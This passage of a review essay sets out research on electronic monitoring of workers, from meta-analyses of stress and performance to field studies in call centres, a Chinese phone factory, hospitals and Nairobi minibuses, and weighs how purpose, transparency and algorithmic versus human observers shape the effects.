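| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
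| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | – |

These correlations are small. If half of a large workforce is monitored and the correlation with stress is 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if monitoring made no difference. But a small shift in the average matters more at the extremes. If 10 percent of unmonitored workers are stressed enough to need help, and stress follows a bell curve, the same correlation would put about 14 percent of monitored workers above that line, or about 40 extra people in a warehouse with 1,000 monitored workers. Siegel and colleagues add that many employees are monitored for hours a day over many years, so even weak effects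 could do serious harm in the long run.

The correlations also vary widely between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and performance has a standard deviation of about 0.10 across studies. If the variation follows a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with noticeably better performance (a correlation above 0.10) in about one setting in seven and noticeably worse performance in nearly one in five. By the same reasoning, monitored workers would be less stressed than others in about a quarter of settings.

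Almost none of this evidence comes from truck drivers or warehouse pickers. Most of the studies took place in call centres or laboratories, and half date from 2009 or earlier. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. Laboratory studies found no link between monitoring and stress, while field studies found a correlation of 0.16, probably because students in a laboratory have no wage or job to lose.

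### Purpose, openness and intrusiveness

The 2020 version by Ravid and colleagues sorts monitoring by its stated purpose. When the purpose was to judge performance, monitored people had worse attitudes to their work than unmonitored people (−0.20). When employers gave no purpose, the figure was −0.27, and performance was also slightly worse. Monitoring for safety or record-keeping was associated with somewhat better performance (0.16). Monitoring meant to help people improve was associated with better attitudes (0.20), but only three samples tested this, and the interval runs from −0.26 to 0.61.

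Siegel and colleagues could not confirm that the stated purpose of monitoring matters. In their data, performance was slightly better when employers gave no purpose (0.03) than when they said they wanted to maintain performance (−0.04). The other analysis showed the opposite pattern, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on transparency and invasiveness is clearer. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Ravid and colleagues call monitoring transparent when people know what it collects and why. They consider it most invasive when it covers a person's thoughts, feelings or bodily state, less invasive when it covers location, and least invasive when it covers only the task. By that ranking, a helmet that transmits a builder's heart rate is more invasive than a warehouse picker's scanner.

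Stress, by contrast, was higher under monitoring whether the system tracked the task or the body, and whether or not the employer had given a reason. An employer who explains the system and limits what it collects can therefore expect less resentment, but there is no good evidence that this makes the work less stressful. None of the studies of monitoring for employees' development measured stress, however, which might affect this conclusion.

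The effects of targets and feedback are harder to judge. Job satisfaction fell more where monitoring came with performance targets (−0.25) than where it did not (−0.08), but the first figure comes from two samples totaling 120 people. Targets can also improve performance, though. Siegel and colleagues cite a field experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use most when they had a set target to meet.

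Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave people feedback, and −0.02 when it did not. But all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces. The comparison is therefore mostly between students and employees, and is weak evidence that feedback raises stress. It also gives little reason to doubt the NIOSH trial, in which coaching from video was the part that worked.

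### Rule-breaking among people who know they are watched

The most surprising result in the table is the small positive link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, because employers often monitor people to stop them breaking rules. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Stripped of agency* that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct.

The researchers first surveyed more than 100 US employees. According to the summary in downes.ca's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, the rule-breaking in their two studies included stealing equipment, deliberately working slowly and cheating on a test. A survey can't show whether the monitoring or the rule-breaking came first, because a company with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras. The researchers therefore ran a second study, in which they gave about 200 employees a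 set of tasks with an opportunity to cheat and told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. Those employees cheated more than the others.

Monitored people were also more likely to say that whoever oversaw the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. On this account, workers start to rely on the system to decide what is right, and anything it doesn't catch begins to seem permitted. This could help explain displacement. A driver who relies on the logging device to define safe driving may feel less obliged to keep to the speed limit, which the device isn't meant to enforce.

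The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly. In an article quoted by Advisory Board (2022), Thiel's team advised managers to present monitoring as a way of "empowering — not punishing — employees". Managers probably need to do more than present it well to treat workers fairly, since workers can see whether the data lead to help or to warnings.

The experiment may overstate how much rule-breaking to expect at work, because participants face no penalty for cheating on a researcher's test, whereas a van driver who covers a camera risks losing the job. The meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues apparently includes this research among its 11 samples on counterproductive behaviour, so it is not independent support. All 11 rely on reports by employees or their colleagues, and someone who resents being monitored may be more willing to admit to slacking.

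Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*, found no such harm in call centres. Employees whose supervisors made more frequent use of the monitoring system did better work and helped their colleagues more, and they did not slack significantly more or less than others. Everyone was monitored, so the study compares supervisors who used the data often with those who rarely did. Supervisors who used it often may also have managed better in other ways, which could explain the results. Still, the results fit the finding from the truck cameras that recording people does little until a supervisor makes good use of the recording.

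### Algorithms and human observers

Amazon's van drivers complained that the monitoring software couldn't detect why they had braked. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) tested whether people object more to being monitored by an algorithm than by a person doing the same job.

In one of their four experiments, 157 students met in small groups on Zoom to think up themes for an amusement park. A research assistant observed some groups, while others saw an account named "AI Technology Feed", which the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group got the same message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone inventing attractions for the park.

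Students with the supposed AI came up with 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 for those with the human observer. When the researchers asked for comments on the study, 31 percent of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 7 percent of the other group. One student complained that the AI monitor "went off" while people were just trying to think.

The assistant in that experiment had spoken to the groups in person, which may have made the message seem kinder. In a second version with 117 participants, both observers appeared only as a named account and sent the message in writing. The gap narrowed but remained, with an average of 6.2 attractions under the AI and 7.7 under the human. Participants under the AI also felt less autonomy, rating it 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 under the human. But those who felt less autonomy did not produce fewer ideas,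 so the loss of autonomy explains the complaints better than it explains the drop in output. Some participants may have been distracted, or tried less hard because they thought a machine could not appreciate a good idea.

In the largest experiment, researchers asked 814 people to imagine selling by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. The researchers varied who did the analysis and what it was for. The table shows the average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

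| Analysis by | Purpose | Felt autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Evaluation | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Human | Evaluation | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Algorithm | Feedback for the employee's development | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Human | Feedback for the employee's development | 3.03 | 4.55 |

Among people monitored by the algorithm, changing the purpose of the monitoring raised felt autonomy by 0.69 points, almost twice the 0.36 gained by replacing the algorithm with a human. Changing the purpose also had three times as large an effect on the intention to quit as replacing the algorithm. When the feedback was only for the employee's benefit, people no longer minded the algorithm more than a person. Laws that require a human to review automated decisions, such as the EU's rules on platform work, may therefore reduce resentment less than limits on how the data can be used. Human review still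 matters for correcting mistakes, which these experiments did not test.

The participants in this last experiment earned 60 cents for imagining a job. None of the four experiments had an unmonitored group, so they can't show how much harm either kind of observer does compared with no observer. They also can't show the effects of years of monitoring. In *Watched but Not Seen*, Jansen, Noorda and colleagues (2025) argue that electronic monitoring resembles imprisonment because it limits workers' liberty, and that it may also affect how far people feel recognised by society.

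### A curtain around the production line

The best-known case of people working better when managers see less of them comes from a factory in southern China, then the world's second-largest maker of mobile phones. For *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), three Chinese-born students worked on its assembly lines for a month, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

Other workers immediately taught the students how to behave when a manager came near. Workers followed the procedure posted at each station when someone was looking, but at other times they used what they called "a ton of little tricks". One team applied bar-code stickers in a way that its student member judged to be at least four times faster than the official method. Some lines used more people than the rules allowed and sent the extras to a rest area when visitors came. The factory's open layout helped workers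 hide this because they could see a manager's coloured hat from far away.

The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so a faster method did not raise their pay. They told the students that explaining an improvement to the engineers took time, needed data they did not have, and could get them into trouble, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty.

Bernstein then ran an experiment that one worker had suggested. Managers hung curtains around two of the factory's 16 lines, chosen at random, for five months. Output on those lines rose from 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, while output on the other lines went from 219 to 218. The curtains therefore added about 25 units an hour, or 11.5 percent. The estimated gain is 15 to 17 units, or 7 to 8 percent, in models that allow for fixed differences between lines.

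The night shift believed that the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, and the crews who began on nights gained as much as those who began on days. This suggests that workers did not speed up because a curtain made them feel special. Workers said they could now fix small problems at once, try out ideas and learn one another's jobs without an outsider interrupting. However, two curtained lines are a small sample, and a capable line leader on one of them could have added to the result.

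With the curtain in place, engineers still followed each line's output on their computers and came when a line stopped, but managers could no longer see how the workers did the job. The experiment therefore supports measuring results and letting workers choose their methods, and it counts against systems that track every movement. This is easy on a phone assembly line, because defective phones show up at the end. A truck driver who follows too closely usually arrives safely, so output alone would not show the employer the risk.

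### Garment workers who raced their own numbers

Counting output doesn't always help either. Aruna Ranganathan and Alan Benson studied an Indian garment factory that had begun to track each worker's output with radio tags. *A Numbers Game* (2020) describes how workers competed against their own earlier numbers, although nobody had asked them to. Unlike the game in Burawoy's machine shop, this one didn't depend on colleagues or an agreed limit on output.

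Productivity rose among workers on simple tasks and fell among those on complex ones. Ranganathan and Benson explain that a count measures nearly everything about a simple job, so workers see a rising number as real progress. On a complex garment, the count leaves out much of the skill and care involved, and workers become discouraged when a good day's work produces a poor score. In older laboratory experiments reviewed by Bhave, monitored people also did better on simple tasks and worse, or no better, on complex ones.

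Monitoring also changes what workers think they are judged on. Bhave cites a 1988 study of one firm in which 80 percent of monitored employees believed that quantity mattered most for their evaluation, while 85 percent of their unmonitored colleagues believed that quality did. Monitored workers who neglect what the system doesn't count may have reasonably inferred the company's priorities from what it does count.

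### Hospital hand-washing after the tracking stopped

Hand-washing ought to suit electronic monitoring better than almost any other task, because it is a single, well-defined action that hospitals want staff to do every time. Siegel and colleagues left hand-washing studies out of their meta-analysis for this reason, so their average effect on performance, which was roughly zero, may understate how much monitoring can improve compliance with one simple safety rule.

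In a 2017 paper in *Management Science*, Bradley Staats and colleagues studied 71 hospital units that used radio tags to track whether each caregiver cleaned their hands. Compliance rose sharply when tracking began, and it rose most in units whose staff had already been more careful. Over three and a half years, the improvement peaked and then gradually shrank, which is consistent with caregivers partly reacting to being watched.

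Several units later stopped tracking individuals, and hand-washing compliance there fell below its level before the system was introduced. Staff may have come to wash their hands because they were tracked, while their earlier motive of protecting patients weakened. This would fit Thiel's idea that monitored people hand over responsibility to whoever is watching. But the researchers did not choose at random which units would stop. Those units may also have had new managers or less money, either of which could have made staff less careful.

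The NIOSH trial did not test whether habits last after monitoring stops, because its cameras kept recording after the coaching ended. Employers that plan to use short-term monitoring to build a habit have little evidence that the habit will last.

### Trackers in Nairobi's minibuses

The strongest evidence in favour of monitoring comes from Kenya, where privately owned minibuses called matatus carry most commuters. The owner sets a daily target, and the driver hands over that amount and keeps any fares left after expenses. If the money falls short, the owner might not hire the driver again. Like American truckers who are paid by the mile, drivers gain by hurrying. Many take rough, unlicensed shortcuts around traffic jams, risking a broken axle or a fine, both of which the owner has to pay for.

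For *Monitoring in Small Firms* (2024), Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer fitted trackers to 255 minibuses whose owners each managed a single vehicle. For six months, 126 randomly chosen owners could use a phone app to see where their minibus went, how long it ran and how often it set off safety alerts, while the other 129 could not. Drivers in both groups knew about the tracker, so the comparison isolates the effect of giving owners the data.

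UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024) reports that owners with the tracker data lowered the daily target by about 5 percent. Their repair costs fell by roughly 45 percent, and by the fourth month their profits were almost 14 percent higher. An earlier version, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021), shows that drivers kept about 400 metres closer to their licensed routes and that the vehicles shook less. The $125 tracker paid for itself in under three months.

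Drivers collected about as much in fares as before but worked about 10 percent longer, in a job where a 14-hour day was already normal. If their own earnings also stayed the same, their hourly pay fell by about 9 percent. The 2021 version estimates that the job became worth $31 less to the driver, a loss of 7 percent, and $41 more to the owner. On those figures, about three-quarters of the owner's gain came from the driver's lost income or free time.

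Even so, 98 percent of drivers said at the end that they preferred driving with the device, because owners trusted them more. The estimate of the driver's loss counts only money, effort and risk, so it leaves out any value drivers place on a better relationship with the owner. Drivers may also have answered favorably out of politeness to researchers who had been paying them for daily reports. But only 26 drivers and owners parted ways during the whole study, so the result can't be due to many unhappy drivers leaving.

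### Suspicion, pay and who keeps the savings

Kenyan drivers gained trust from a tracker much like the devices that made American truckers feel like criminals. One reason is that the tracker replaced daytime phone calls from owners in Nairobi and occasional observers along the route. David Schönholzer, one of the economists, told UC Santa Cruz that honest drivers had struggled to convince owners they had done their job. The tracker gave them proof, which veteran American truckers with long safety records needed much less.

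The effect of monitoring also depends on what the employer can change. Matatu owners could use the data to renegotiate the job with a driver they spoke to every day. A lower target slightly reduced the driver's reason to take risks, and owners could ask for longer hours on the licensed route instead. The ELD mandate did not change American truckers' pay per mile. However, the cut in the Kenyan target was only about $1.60 a day, and in the 2021 version it was not statistically significant. Owners' new ability to see the shortcuts probably affected drivers' behavior more than the lower target did.

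Owners could have afforded to share more of the gains with drivers. By the sixth month, repairs cost owners $2 a day less, while drivers had been taking home about $9.60 a day. Giving drivers half of that saving would have raised their income by about 10 percent, enough to pay for the extra hours at the old rate. The workers in Bernstein's phone factory had a similar grievance, since they knew how to speed up production but would have earned nothing by telling anyone.

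In *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2019) report that owners used the tracker to prevent damage they paid for, but giving them safety data did not by itself make driving safer for passengers. Safety improved only when the researchers offered drivers cash to drive more safely.
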